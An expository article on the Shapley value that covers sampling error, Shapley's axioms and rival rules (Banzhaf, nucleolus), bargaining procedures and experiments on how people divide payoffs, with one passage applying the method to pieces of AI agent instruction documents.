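People who cannot value every group can estimate the shares by sampling. Wei and Wei call a 2009 paper by Castro, Gómez and Tejada a landmark in this approach. The method draws m random orders in which the members could join the team, then averages the amount each member adds on joining. In every order these amounts sum to the full team's worth, so the estimated shares do too, although the division between members can be wrong.

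#### How large the error is

A team that needs all n of its members shows how large the sampling error can be, because each member's true share is known to be 1/n of the payoff. Suppose someone who doesn't know that every member is needed estimates the shares by sampling m random orders of arrival. In each order, a given member has a 1/n chance of arriving last and adding the whole payoff, and otherwise adds nothing. The member's estimated share of the payoff is the fraction of the m orders in which they arrived last.

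Taking the payoff as 1, the average of this estimate is 1/n, which is correct. Its standard deviation, a measure of how far a typical estimate falls from the average, is the square root of (1/n)(1 − 1/n)/m, as for any proportion in a random sample. Dividing by the true share of 1/n gives the relative error:

relative error = √((n − 1) / m)

With 20 members and 100 random orders, the relative standard error is √(19/100), or about 44%. If the payoff is 100, each member should get 5, but a typical estimate is off by about 2.2. A member who came last three times would get 3, and one who came last seven times would get 7. There is about an 11% chance that at least one of the 20 never comes last and so gets nothing.

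Reducing the error to 5% of a share takes 7,600 orders. Halving that error takes four times as many, because the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of orders.

*Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) proves an upper limit on the error for any team. With probability at least 1 − δ, every member's estimate from M sampled orders is within B√(2 ln(2n/δ)/M) of the true share, where n is the number of members and B is the most that any member could add to any group. For 20 members, 100 orders and 95% confidence, the limit is about 37% of B. If every member is needed to produce a payoff of 100, B is 100 and each share is 5, so the limit allows an error of about 37. Guaranteeing an error of at most 1 would take about 134,000 orders. If the measured worths are wrong by up to ε, the shares can be wrong by up to a further 2ε, which more sampling cannot reduce.

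Sampling is more accurate when members' contributions vary less from one order to another. *Organizational Learning in Materials Discovery Campaigns* (2026) checks the method on a case with seven data sources and known worths for all 128 groups. With 3,000 random orders, the largest error in any share was typically below 0.001 on the scale used for the worths. But sampling isn't needed for a case this small, because seven members have only 5,040 possible orders and the shares can be calculated exactly from the 128 worths.

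Two sources in the same case have exactly equal shares. Sampling will nearly always put one slightly ahead, however many orders it uses, so estimates that differ by less than the sampling error don't show which share is larger.

When the worths follow a known formula, calculation can work much better than sampling. Wei and Wei study networks in which each device has a known probability of working, independent of the others. For 100 devices, their method was more than 2,000 times as accurate as sampling 100,000 orders and used less than 1/2,000 of the arithmetic.

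#### Why random groups miss a needed member

Testing a member's contribution on random groups, chosen by tossing a coin for each of the other members, almost never works in a team of 20 where everyone is needed. The member makes a difference only if the other 19 are all present, and the chance that 19 coins all come up heads is 1 in 524,288. Someone who tested 10,000 random groups would probably find no effect and conclude that the member contributes nothing.

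Random orders avoid this because each order adds members one at a time, forming a group of every size. Each order includes exactly one group of 19, so it shows the full effect of one member.

Wei and Wei describe a 1972 result by Guillermo Owen that explains the difference. Suppose that every member arrives at a random moment between time 0 and time 1. At time t, each of the 19 others is present with probability t, so all 19 are present with probability t¹⁹. The average of t¹⁹ from time 0 to time 1 is 1/20, which is the correct share. Tossing coins uses only t = 1/2, where the probability is (1/2)¹⁹, but most of a needed member's effect comes when t is close to 1.

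### Measuring what a group is worth

A team usually cannot run its project again without one of its members, but a computer system can often be run again without some of its parts. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) do this in *What Is a Skill Worth?* with "skills", documents of rules, examples and scripts that an AI agent reads before a task. They treat the pieces of a document as the members. To measure the worth of a group of pieces, they give the agent a version of the document with only those pieces, have it attempt a set of tasks, and average the scores that a program assigns.

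On a set of spreadsheet tasks, for example, the agent scored 27.5% without the document and 77.5% with it, so the payoff to divide was 50 percentage points. The method still works when the empty group scores 27.5% rather than zero, because the formula uses only differences between worths.

The experimenter still has to decide what it means to leave a member out. Deleting a rule removes its content but also shortens the document, which can help the agent by itself. Li and colleagues therefore measure each group twice, once with the missing pieces deleted and once with neutral text of the same length in their place. The difference shows how much a piece hurts the agent's performance through its length alone.

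The measurements are expensive. For a document of 50 pieces, 40 tasks and only 10 random orders, the full procedure would take 40,800 runs of the agent. Li and colleagues reduce this in several ways:

- They use every step of an order. Adding the pieces one at a time gives a marginal contribution for each piece, so a single order provides information about all of them.
- They test each order on 8 tasks instead of 40, and use the same 8 throughout that order. If the group with a piece and the group without it faced different tasks, a difference in difficulty could look like a contribution.
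- They stop adding pieces once the score is about as high as the full document's, and count the remaining pieces in that order as adding nothing.

By the formula, about 1,900 runs are then enough. Stopping a run early suits a document with many redundant pieces. It would save nothing for a team that needs every member, because the score stays at zero until the last one joins. It can also miss the harm done by a late member if another late member makes up for it.

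The alternative that takes less computation is to remove one piece at a time from the full document, which measures counterfactual contributions. In documents that Li and colleagues built as a test, this method gave nothing to either of two pieces that did the same job, and it double-counted the value of two pieces that needed each other. On the spreadsheet tasks, the separate contributions added up to a loss of 50 points, although the document had produced a gain of 50. The sampled Shapley values added up to between 95% and 104% of the measured gain in all four sets of tasks.

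That agreement is little evidence that the individual shares are accurate, because the amounts in any complete order add up to the total automatically. The spreadsheet document had 49 pieces, and the sample was 12 orders. For a team of that size in which every member is needed, the relative error would be √(48/12), or 200%. The pieces of a real document depend on one another much less than that, and the estimates were good enough to be useful. Deleting the pieces with the lowest estimated values first preserved the agent's performance better than choosing deletions from the one-at-a-time results.

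### When one contribution presupposes another

Some groups of pieces make no sense. If one piece of a document tells the agent to run a script and the script is missing, the agent's score measures how it copes with a broken document. Li and colleagues therefore use only orders in which each piece arrives after everything it refers to. Ulrich Faigle and Walter Kern introduced this kind of restriction in a 1992 article.

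Suppose a team has three members, x, y and z, who are all needed to produce the payoff, and y can join only after x. Of the six possible joining orders, only xyz, xzy and zxy are allowed. In each order, the last member to join is credited with the whole payoff, because the team produces nothing without them. Member y comes last in two of these orders and z in one, so on average y gets two thirds of the payoff, z one third and x nothing. Without the restriction, each gets a third.

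When each member must join after the members they depend on, those earlier members can lose a great deal because they can never join last. If x's work has no value until y uses it, x receives nothing for making y's work possible.

The result also depends on how likely each allowed order is. A natural way to draw an order is to choose at random, at each step, among the members who are allowed to arrive next. At the start these are x and z. Half of the time z comes first, and the order must be zxy. The other half is split evenly between xyz and xzy, so y gets three quarters and z gets one quarter. Li and colleagues use a method of this kind and say that changing it would change the value itself.

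The ordinary formula can often handle the dependence without restricting the orders. In the Indian vaccination programme, averaging both orders gave the government 3.25 million vaccinations, although reminders alone would have vaccinated nobody. If only the actual order counts, the government gets 3 million and no credit for making the reminders useful. Restricting the orders makes more sense when the impossible group cannot be given a meaningful worth, as with the broken document.

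At the extreme, only the order in which members actually joined counts, and each member gets what he or she added on joining. Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *It Pays to Brag?*, note that this chronological credit still divides the whole payoff, gives nothing to null members and adds up across projects. It does not treat members with identical worths alike, since whichever of A and B arrived second would get the whole 100.

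## The axioms that justify the split

Many rules can divide a payoff, including chronological credit. People usually justify choosing the Shapley value over the others with a theorem from Shapley's 1953 article. The article lists a few conditions, called axioms, that a fair division should meet, and proves that only the Shapley value meets all of them for every possible list of worths. To dispute their share, a member then has to show that one of the worths is wrong or one of the axioms is unreasonable.

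### The four axioms

A rule takes a list of worths v and gives each member i a share φᵢ(v). Textbooks usually state four axioms, with N for the full team:

- *Efficiency*: the shares add up to exactly what the full team produces. The sum of φᵢ(v) over all members is v(N).
- *Symmetry*: two members who add the same amount to every group get the same share. If v(S and i) = v(S and j) for every group S that contains neither of them, then φᵢ(v) = φⱼ(v).
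- *Null member*: someone who adds nothing to any group gets nothing. If v(S and i) = v(S) for every group S, then φᵢ(v) = 0.
- *Additivity*: if a team has two separate projects with worths v and w, each member's share of the two together is the sum of his or her shares of each. In symbols, φᵢ(v + w) = φᵢ(v) + φᵢ(w).

Shapley's own version had three axioms, because he combined efficiency and the null-member condition.

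Serrano points out that the name "efficiency" is misleading, because the axiom only requires the payouts to add up to the amount available. The lecture course *Topics in Cooperative Game Theory* (Casajus, 2012) gives the example of two people who can earn 2 each alone but only 3 together. Under the axiom they must divide the 3, and the Shapley value gives each of them 1.5, although the efficient choice would be to work separately and earn 4 in total.

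### Equal shares need only two of them

A and B each hold half of the device, and each adds 0 to the empty group, the only group that includes neither of them. Symmetry therefore requires equal shares. Efficiency makes the shares add up to 100, so each gets 50. In an all-needed team of n members with a payoff of V, any two members are also symmetric, so each gets V/n. If the list also includes C, who has nothing to do with the device, the null-member axiom gives C nothing and the other shares are unchanged.

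Most of the controversy about the axioms is about additivity. The argument for splitting the payoff equally when every member is needed does not use that axiom, so someone who rejects it can still accept the equal split.

Additivity is needed when the worths combine cases that the other axioms can only settle separately. Suppose again that a supplier will sell A a copy of B's half for 20, so that A is worth 80 alone, B is worth 0 alone and the two together are worth 100. A and B are not alike, and neither is a null member, so the other axioms require only that the shares add up to 100. They would allow B to take everything. Additivity allows the worths to be split into two parts and the shares from each part added. A gets all of the 80 that it can earn alone, because B adds nothing to that part. A and B get 10 each of the 20 that they can save only together, because they are alike in that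 part. The shares are therefore 90 and 10.

### Why only one rule satisfies all four

The general proof treats every team in the way the last example treated A and B.

1. *Break the worths into all-needed teams.* For any group T, write u(T) for the list of worths in which a group is worth 1 if it includes everyone in T, and 0 otherwise. The worth of any group S is the sum of the joint surpluses d(T) of all the groups T within S. This means that v is the sum of d(T) × u(T) over all groups T, and there is only one way to write it as such a sum.
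2. *Divide each part.* In the list d(T) × u(T), people outside T are null members and get nothing. The people inside T are all alike, so by symmetry they get equal shares. By efficiency, those shares add up to d(T). If T has t members, each of them gets d(T)/t.
3. *Add the parts.* By additivity, member i's share of v is the sum of d(T)/t over all the groups T that include i.

The axioms determine the split at every step, so at most one rule can satisfy them. The result is the joint-surplus formula for the Shapley value.

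We can use the orders of arrival to check that the Shapley value satisfies all four axioms. In each order, the members' contributions add up to the worth of the full team, so their averages do too. A null member adds 0 in every order, so their average is 0. With two separate projects, what a member adds on arrival is the sum of what they add to each, so the averages also add. For symmetry, suppose i and j add the same to every group. We can pair each order with the one in which i and j swap places. Then i adds in one order what j adds in the other, so their averages are equal.

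Some of the parts can be negative, like the joint surplus of −900 for the trio of musicians, whose duos can earn 800, 600 and 400. A critic could reasonably refuse to say how a team should divide a loss of 900, since nobody would form a team to lose money.

The proof can avoid sharing a loss by moving the negative part to the other side of the equation. Suppose the musicians also have a recording session that pays 900 if all three come and nothing otherwise. Together, the evening and the session are worth 800, 600 and 400 to the three duos and 1,800 to the trio, the same as three separate duo jobs paying 800, 600 and 400. The axioms divide the pay for each duo job equally between its two players, which gives the musicians 700, 600 and 500 in total. They also give each musician 300 for the session. By additivity, the evening must account for the remaining 400, 300 and 200.

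None of the axioms involves an order of arrival or an average. Serrano finds it surprising that the proof leads to marginal contributions, since only the null-member axiom hints at them.

### Rules that break one axiom

Casajus shows that none of the axioms is redundant by giving, for each one, a rule that breaks it and satisfies the other three. The table applies four rules of this kind to the musicians' evening, for which the trio earns 900. The weighted value gives musician 1 a weight of 3 and the other two a weight of 1 each.

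| Rule | Axiom broken | Musician 1 | Musician 2 | Musician 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | none | 400 | 300 | 200 | 900 |
| Equal split | null member | 300 | 300 | 300 | 900 |
| Weighted Shapley value | symmetry | 510 | 220 | 170 | 900 |
| Banzhaf value | efficiency | 475 | 375 | 275 | 1,125 |
| Nucleolus | additivity | 500 | 300 | 100 | 900 |

The equal split gives everyone on the list the same share, so a fourth person who could not play an instrument would get 225. The weighted value divides each joint surplus in proportion to fixed weights, so two members who add the same amount to every group can get different shares.

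#### The Banzhaf value

The Banzhaf value takes its name from John Banzhaf, an American lawyer who used this kind of calculation in the 1960s to measure voting power. It is a member's average marginal contribution when every group of the other members is equally likely:

βᵢ(v) = (1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹) × sum over all groups S without i of [v(S and i) − v(S)]

Tossing a coin for each of the other members to decide whether to include them would measure this, but that method almost never detects a needed member of a large team.

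If a payoff of 1 requires all three members of a team, each member adds something only when both of the others are present. That is one of the four groups the other two can form (nobody, either one alone, or both), so each member's Banzhaf value is 1/4, and 1/4 of the payoff is left over. With ten needed members, each gets 1/512 and about 98% of the payoff is left over. In other teams the values add up to more than the payoff. The musicians' values, for example, together exceed their fee by 225.

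This doesn't matter if the purpose is to compare members' influence, because nobody is paid out of a fixed sum. To divide money, one could rescale the values to the right total, but that breaks additivity. For the evening, the musicians' values would shrink by a fifth to 380, 300 and 220. For the recording session, their Banzhaf values would grow from 225 to 300 each. Musician 1 would thus get 680 if the team settled the two jobs separately. If the team settled them together, musician 1 would get 700, because the Banzhaf values already add up to 1,800 without rescaling.

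#### The nucleolus

The nucleolus, which the economist David Schmeidler introduced in 1969, is designed for stability. For any proposed division, a group's gain is what its members receive minus what they could earn without the others. The nucleolus is the division that makes the smallest of these gains as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on.

In the musicians' evening, each musician belongs to two duos, so the duos receive 2 × 900 = 1,800 in total, which equals the sum of their worths. Their gains must therefore add up to 0, so the smallest gain is at most 0, and it is 0 only if all three are. Only the division 500, 300 and 100 makes all three gains 0, and under it no duo could do better by leaving. For the recording session, the nucleolus gives each musician 300, as does any rule that satisfies efficiency and symmetry.

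Settled separately, the two jobs therefore bring the musicians 800, 600 and 400. If they settle both jobs at once, they have 1,800 to divide. Whatever musician 3 gets, the gains of musician 3 and of the duo of 1 and 2 add up to 1,800 − 800, or 1,000. The smaller of these two gains is largest when both are 500, so musician 3 gets 500. The same argument for musician 2 and the duo of 1 and 3 gives musician 2 a share of 600, which leaves 700 for musician 1. The nucleolus of the combined jobs is therefore 700, 600 and 500, which differs from the sum of the separate ones.

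Casajus describes a simpler rule that also breaks only additivity. It shares the payoff equally among all members except the null ones. If only A can do a job worth 100 and only B can do another worth 20, the rule gives A 100 and B 20 when they settle the jobs separately. When they settle both jobs together, neither is a null member, so each gets 60.

### Is additivity a principle of fairness?

Of the four axioms, additivity has the weakest claim to be a principle of fairness. Serrano calls it the axiom with the least normative content and regards it as a mathematical property that keeps the solution simple to compute. People might defend a division by appealing to efficiency, symmetry or the null-member condition, but few would object to a division because it wasn't additive.

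One reason to doubt additivity is that negotiating two jobs together can differ from negotiating them separately, even when the jobs do not affect each other. If the musicians negotiate only about the evening, musicians 1 and 2 can threaten to take their duo fee of 800 and leave musician 3 with nothing. If the recording session is part of the same deal, they would also lose the session by leaving, so the threat is much weaker. There is good reason for a rule that accounts for such threats, such as the nucleolus, to give musician 3 more from the combined deal than from two separate deals, but additivity does not allow it.

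Additivity also forbids compensation between projects. If musician 3 did badly out of the evening, the others might want to make up for it in the session, but what a member earned from one project can't affect their share of the next.

Additivity still has a practical defence, because it gives each member the same total whether jobs are settled separately or together. Without it, members can gain from the choice. Under the nucleolus, for example, musician 1 would get 800 if the two jobs were settled separately and 700 if they were settled together, while musician 3 would get 400 separately and 500 together. The two would want different arrangements and would need another rule to decide between them.

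Hart's survey *Advances in Value Theory* (1990) replaces the sum with an average. If one of two equally likely games will be played, a player's value beforehand should be the average of their values in the two games. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether the musicians get the evening or the session. Musician 1's Shapley value is 400 for the evening and 300 for the session, an average of 350. If the three sign a contract before the toss, each group's worth is the average of its two possible worths, and musician 1's Shapley value is again 350.

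The nucleolus gives musician 1 an expected 400 for signing after the coin lands (the average of 500 and 300) but only 350 for signing beforehand. It gives musician 3 an expected 200 for waiting and 250 for signing beforehand, so the two would disagree about when to sign.

This is a good argument if the shares are meant to estimate in advance what each position is worth, which was Shapley's original question. It assumes that members care only about their average payoff. It is less persuasive when the team has already been paid and the members want to know how much each of them deserves, because no uncertainty remains to average over.

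The axioms must also hold for imaginary teams. The proof derived the musicians' shares by working out how they would divide fees for jobs that nobody had offered them. *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) weakened this requirement. It proved that the axioms still single out a team's Shapley value if they hold only for lists of worths made by adding and subtracting that team's own subgames, which are its worths with only some of the members taking part. The musicians would still have to accept additivity, but only for combinations of their own fees.

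### Reaching the same shares without additivity

Three later results derive the Shapley value from principles that are easier to defend in an argument about money.

#### Pay that depends only on what a member adds

The economist H. Peyton Young replaced both additivity and the null-member axiom with one condition, strong monotonicity. He introduced it in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity* (1982), an early version of an article he published in 1985. If the worths change and none of a member's marginal contributions falls, that member's share must not fall either. It follows that if all of a member's marginal contributions stay the same, so does the share. Young's proof relies on this weaker condition, called marginality, rather than on full strong monotonicity. He showed that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies efficiency, symmetry and marginality.

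For example, A and B can earn 60 by doing one job together, and A and C can earn 40 by doing another together.

B adds nothing to the job that A and C do, so B's marginal contributions, and by marginality B's share, would be the same if that job did not exist. With only the first job left, C adds nothing to any group. C's marginal contributions are the same as in a team that can produce nothing, where efficiency and symmetry give everyone 0, so C gets 0. A and B are alike, so they get 30 each. B's share of the two jobs is therefore 30.

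The same reasoning with the other job removed gives C 20. It doesn't work for A, who takes part in both jobs, but efficiency leaves A with the remaining 50. These are the Shapley values, found without adding up shares from separate projects.

The general proof repeats this step. Suppose a team has several joint surpluses and the result holds for every team with fewer. If some joint surplus belongs to a group that does not include member i, deleting it leaves i's marginal contributions unchanged. Member i's share is therefore the same as in the simpler team, where it is the Shapley value by assumption. This covers everyone except the members who belong to every group with a joint surplus. Those members are all alike, so they divide equally whatever the others leave, as they do under the Shapley value.

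Marginality is weaker than the two axioms it replaces, since Casajus shows that additivity and the null-member axiom together imply it. If a member's marginal contributions are the same under v and w, that member is a null member in the difference v − w and gets 0 there, so by additivity the member's shares in v and w are equal. Young considered his condition only slightly stronger than the null-member axiom. Hart calls it surprising that additivity then follows from the other three axioms.

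Unlike additivity, marginality is easy to recognise as an opinion about pay. A member's share should not change because of fees to which that member makes no difference. The nucleolus can violate even a mild version of this idea. Young cites an example by Nimrod Megiddo in which the full team earns more and every smaller group's worth stays the same, but the nucleolus gives some member less. The Shapley value would give every member an equal part of the increase.

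People who want to share good luck will reject marginality. If B and C find a rich client who doesn't need A, A gets nothing from it under marginality, however long the three have worked together. Many partnerships choose to pool their fees instead.

#### Equal losses from a breakup

Myerson (1980), in *Conference Structures and Fair Allocation Rules*, starts from the idea that two people who cooperate should gain equally from it. In his model, members cooperate by holding meetings, which he calls conferences, and their payoffs depend on which meetings take place. A rule is fair if cancelling any one meeting would change the payoffs of all its participants by the same amount. He proved that exactly one rule is fair. It gives the Shapley value when payoffs are in money and any group can meet.

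Myerson showed that his fairness condition is equivalent to another one, which he called *balanced contributions*. It compares what two members would lose if the other one withdrew:

φᵢ(N) − φᵢ(N without j) = φⱼ(N) − φⱼ(N without i)

Here φᵢ(N without j) is what member i would get in a team without j, under the same rule.

For A and B, both sides are their shares, because each would get 0 if the other left. The shares must therefore be equal. The same is true in any team that needs all its members, because one person's departure leaves everyone with 0.

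The musicians' shares follow from the condition in two stages. If a musician dropped out, the other two would be a pair of equals and would split their duo fee. Musicians 1 and 2 would get 400 each, 1 and 3 would get 300 each, and 2 and 3 would get 200 each. For the trio, apply the condition to each pair:

- Musician 1 would get 300 without musician 2, and musician 2 would get 200 without musician 1. Their losses are equal only if musician 1's share of the trio's fee is 100 higher than musician 2's.
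- Musician 2 would get 400 without musician 3, and musician 3 would get 300 without musician 2. Musician 2's share must therefore be 100 higher than musician 3's.

The only shares that meet both conditions and add up to 900 are 400, 300 and 200. Musicians 1 and 2 would each lose 100 if the other left. Musicians 2 and 3 would each gain 100 if the other left, because they compete for the place beside musician 1.

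This is probably the easiest justification to use in a real negotiation. If A asks for 60 of the 100, B can answer that a breakup would then cost A 60 and B only 40, so A has more reason than B to keep the deal. Under the equal split, neither can make that argument. Myerson also proved that if merging groups never reduces what they can earn, an additional meeting never hurts the people who attend it.

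Myerson acknowledges that the condition depends on comparing one person's gains with another's. A loss of 50 may be trivial for A and ruinous for B, so equal losses in money can affect them differently.

#### One number for each team

Counterfactual contributions do not add up to the payoff. In 1989, Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell found that they do if each contribution is measured as the difference a member makes to another number, called the *potential* of the team. Hart's survey describes the potential.

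Write P(N) for the potential of the team N, with a potential of 0 for a team of nobody. Each member's share is the difference that he or she makes to the potential, P(N) − P(N without i). The only requirement is that these shares add up to the payoff. For a team of n members, this means:

P(N) = [v(N) + sum of P(N without i) over all members] / n

The potential of each team thus follows from the potentials of the teams with one member fewer. A and B each have a potential of 0 alone, so the pair has a potential of 100/2 = 50. Adding either one to the other raises the potential by 50, and the two increases add up to 100.

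For the musicians, the potentials of the duos are half their fees, or 400, 300 and 200. The potential of the trio is (900 + 400 + 300 + 200) / 3 = 600. Without musician 1 it falls to 200, without musician 2 to 300 and without musician 3 to 400. Subtracting these from 600 gives the Shapley values again, 400, 300 and 200.

Hart stresses that this derivation uses only the team in question and its smaller teams, with no second project and no comparison between different lists of worths. It is also a quick way to calculate the shares for small teams. It is less direct as an argument about fairness, because it does not explain why the difference people make to the potential should determine their pay. Its appeal is that it keeps the familiar principle of paying people for the difference they make and changes only the total against which that difference is measured.

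### What the other axioms leave out

Symmetry looks like the safest of the axioms, since it is hard to argue that people in the same position should get different shares. But it counts two people as being in the same position whenever they add the same amounts, whatever else may distinguish them. Wei and Wei give a formula for the difference between two members' shares that shows how strict this is. With s for the number of members in S, it is:

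φᵢ − φⱼ = sum over all groups S without i or j of [s! × (n − 2 − s)! / (n − 1)!] × [v(S and i) − v(S and j)]

For musicians 1 and 2, S can be the empty group or musician 3 alone, and each has a weight of one half. Neither musician can earn anything alone, so the empty group adds nothing to the gap between their shares. With musician 3, musician 1 can earn 600 and musician 2 can earn 400, a difference of 200. Half of that is 100, so musician 1's share is 100 larger than musician 2's.

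The formula uses only the worths of the coalitions, so the shares stay the same if one musician practised for months, took a risk or badly needs the money. A team that wants effort, risk or need to count has to include them in the worths, settle them separately before dividing the payoff, or give up the symmetry axiom and assign weights to the members.

The null-member axiom leaves out solidarity, as Casajus notes. Suppose a fourth musician belongs to the group but is too ill to play, and adds nothing to what any subset of the members can earn. The Shapley value gives this musician 0, whereas an equal split would give a quarter of the fee. Many groups would want to pay a sick member something, and some would say that such support is the point of belonging to a group.

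Efficiency, the requirement that the shares add up to the whole payoff, is hard to dispute when the members own the payoff, because any money left undivided is wasted. It can be the wrong requirement for assigning credit, because it is useful to know how much the payoff would fall without each member, even though those amounts need not add up to the total.

The axioms therefore express a view of fairness in which members deserve exactly what they add. Experiments can test whether most people hold this view.

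### Bargaining to the same shares

The Shapley value can also be justified without appealing to fairness, by describing a procedure in which members who pursue their own interests end up with it. The random-proposer procedure in Hart and Mas-Colell's *Bargaining and Value* (1996) gave A and B 50 each on average, and it works for a team of any size in which every member is needed.

Suppose all n members are needed to produce a payoff of V. As before, the talks restart with probability δ after a refusal. Otherwise the proposer drops out, and the others have nothing to divide.

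Let E be what each member expects from a fresh round, and suppose that members behave the same way in each round, whatever happened earlier. A member who refuses an offer has a chance δ of a fresh round worth E, and otherwise gets 0. Refusing is therefore worth δE, so the proposer offers δE to each of the other n − 1 members and keeps the rest. Each member is the proposer with probability 1/n, which gives:

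E = (1/n) × [V − (n − 1)δE] + ((n − 1)/n) × δE

The terms with δ cancel, so E = V/n for any δ. Each responder gets δV/n, and the proposer keeps V − (n − 1)δV/n. The proposer has no reason to make an offer that someone will refuse, because a refusal would leave the proposer with only δV/n.

With four members and a payoff of 100, the amounts are:

| Probability δ that talks continue | Each responder gets | Proposer keeps | Each member expects |
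|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 12.5 | 62.5 | 25 |
| 0.9 | 22.5 | 32.5 | 25 |
| 0.99 | 24.75 | 25.75 | 25 |

When a refusal is likely to end the talks, each person's payoff depends almost entirely on who happens to be chosen to propose, and the split is equal only on average. As δ approaches 1, the proposer's advantage disappears and everyone's payoff approaches 25.

Refusing is worth more in teams where smaller groups can also earn something. The musicians' evening is simplest when δ is 0, because any refusal then removes the proposer at once. If musician 1 proposes and someone refuses, musicians 2 and 3 can earn 400 as a duo, and each expects 200. Musician 1 must therefore offer them 200 each and can keep 500.

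| Proposer | Musician 1 gets | Musician 2 gets | Musician 3 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musician 1 | 500 | 200 | 200 |
| Musician 2 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Musician 3 | 400 | 400 | 100 |
| Average | 400 | 300 | 200 |

The result holds for every δ below 1, and Serrano explains it by comparing the procedure with Shapley's axioms. Members accept the first offer, so none of the payoff is lost. Members who add the same amounts behave the same way, and the equations for members' payoffs are additive. A null member can't get anything, because the others lose nothing when that person leaves.

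Part of the conclusion is therefore built into the rules of the procedure. Suppose A and B had to negotiate with C, who contributes nothing to the device, and a refusal ended the whole project instead of removing only the proposer. C could then block the deal as effectively as A or B. If chosen to propose, C could offer the others 0 and keep the 100. Each of the three would expect 33.33, the equal split. In Hart and Mas-Colell's version, A and B would refuse any offer from C of less than 50 each, since they could build the device after C had left.

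The argument also assumes that members ignore past rounds. Otherwise, a member could, for example, reject a good offer to punish someone for an earlier one, and other outcomes may become possible. In 1995, Vijay Krishna and Serrano studied when the result holds without this assumption.

Other procedures lead to the same shares. In the earliest, published by Faruk Gul in 1989, members meet in random pairs, and one offers to buy the other's resources. If the other accepts, the seller leaves with the money and the buyer carries on with both sets of resources. If members lose little by waiting, take every opportunity to trade, and ignore what happened in past rounds, their average payoffs come close to the Shapley value.

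David Pérez-Castrillo and David Wettstein removed the randomness in 2001 by making members bid for the right to propose. A and B each bid a sum to pay the other, and the higher bidder pays it and makes the proposal. If the other refuses, the two separate and each is left with half a device. The proposer can therefore offer 0 and keep the 100, so winning is worth 100 minus the winner's own bid, and losing is worth the other person's bid. If A bids 40, B can bid 41 and end up with 59. If A bids 60, B does better to bid less and collect the 60. Both bidding 50 is the only case where neither can gain by changing their bid. Whoever wins then pays 50 and keeps 50, so the split is equal every time, not just on average.

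When members cannot pay each other, Hart and Mas-Colell's bargaining procedure leads a team in which every member is needed toward the *Nash bargaining solution*, the division that maximizes the product of the members' gains. E and F, who had 12 hours on a machine to share, gain 2 and 1 per hour. If E gets h hours, the product is 2h × (12 − h), which is largest when h is 6. Each therefore gets 6 hours, the same division that Shapley's extension of his value gave them.

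## How people divide such payoffs in experiments

If the axioms express a widely shared view of fairness, people with nothing at stake should divide a payoff roughly as the Shapley value does. Economists have tested this by giving volunteers a list of worths and some money to divide among the members, and by letting members bargain over the money themselves. In both settings, people usually give more to members who add more. But their divisions tend to be closer to equal than the Shapley value, and they often pay something to a member who adds nothing.

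### Outsiders dividing other people's money

The trio of musicians with a $900 fee comes from an experiment that de Clippel and Rozen ran at Brown University in three versions between 2013 and 2018. In the quiz version, three participants in each session, the recipients, answered trivia questions to collect imaginary objects in electronic baskets. Objects had value only in matching sets, such as a left and a right shoe, and no basket was worth anything alone. The other participants, the deciders, saw what each combination of baskets was worth, but not the questions or the objects. They divided the value of all three baskets among the recipients, who were paid according to one randomly drawn decision. Deciders earned a dollar per decision whatever they chose, so they had no financial reason to favour anyone.

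The no-quiz version handed out the same baskets at random. In the story version, deciders divided the fee of three imaginary musicians, with every worth multiplied by ten. The three versions had 89, 112 and 85 deciders, and each decider saw seven lists of worths. Four of the lists gave these results in the quiz version, in dollars:

| Worth of pairs 1–2, 1–3 and 2–3 | Worth of all three | Shapley value | Average division |
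|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 0, 0 | 60 | 30, 30, 0 | 24.30, 24.36, 11.34 |
| 40, 40, 0 | 40 | 26.67, 6.67, 6.67 | 17.70, 11.42, 10.88 |
| 40, 40, 0 | 70 | 36.67, 16.67, 16.67 | 27.71, 21.57, 20.72 |
| 80, 60, 40 | 90 | 40, 30, 20 | 34.02, 29.04, 26.94 |

The first row tests symmetry and the null-member axiom. Recipients 1 and 2 are alike, and their averages differ by six cents. Recipient 3 adds nothing to any group but got $11.34 on average, more than half an equal share. About 35% of the deciders gave recipient 3 nothing, as the axiom requires, and 41% split the money equally. In the story version, the null member got $95 out of $600 on average.

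The second and third rows test additivity. The worths in the third row are those in the second plus a project that pays $30 if all three take part and nothing otherwise. If people would split that project's payoff equally, additivity requires each recipient to get $10 more. The average increases were $10.01, $10.15 and $9.84. Across the three versions, eight of the nine increases were statistically indistinguishable from an equal share. No list in the experiment described an all-needed team, so this comparison is its closest evidence on how people would divide such a team's payoff.

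Another list was the average of two others, so additivity requires its shares to be the average of theirs. The shares met this requirement in the quiz and no-quiz versions, but not for two of the three musicians in the story version. In the averaged list the trio earned $500, and 21 deciders chose 300, 100 and 100, the only division under which no duo could do better alone. To be consistent, they would have had to give one musician the whole $400 in the story version of the second row, but only five did.

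The experiment could not test efficiency, because deciders had to hand out all the money. It also excluded the 12 of 286 deciders who chose unequal shares for a list in which all three recipients were alike.

### A mixture of equal split and Shapley value

The averages fit efficiency, symmetry and additivity well, but not the null-member axiom. If nobody in a team of three can earn anything alone, the first three axioms determine the division rule except for one number.

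By additivity, each joint surplus can be divided separately. The three members must split the trio's surplus equally. Each pair's surplus must go in equal parts to the two members who produce it, but some fraction of it may go to the outsider. That fraction has to be the same for every pair. Otherwise, if member 1 did one job with member 2 and another with member 3 for the same pay, members 2 and 3 would be alike but get different totals. If the outsider's fraction is 0, the result is the Shapley value, and if it is one third, the result is the equal split. Anything in between is a weighted average of the two, which economists call an *egalitarian Shapley value*:

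share of member i = α × φᵢ + (1 − α) × v(N) / n

The weight α is 1 for the Shapley value and 0 for the equal split. Reinoud Joosten described this family of rules in a 1996 doctoral thesis, well before these experiments.

De Clippel and Rozen estimated α at 0.368 in the quiz version, 0.369 in the no-quiz version and 0.613 in the story version. In each version, α alone accounted for about 98% or more of the variation in average shares.

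For the musicians' $900 fee, a weight of 0.613 changes the Shapley shares of 400, 300 and 200 to 361, 300 and 239. The deciders' averages were 374, 296 and 231. Musicians 1 and 2 could earn 800 as a duo. They would get 700 together under the Shapley value and only about 670 under these averages, so they would have even less reason to accept the averages.

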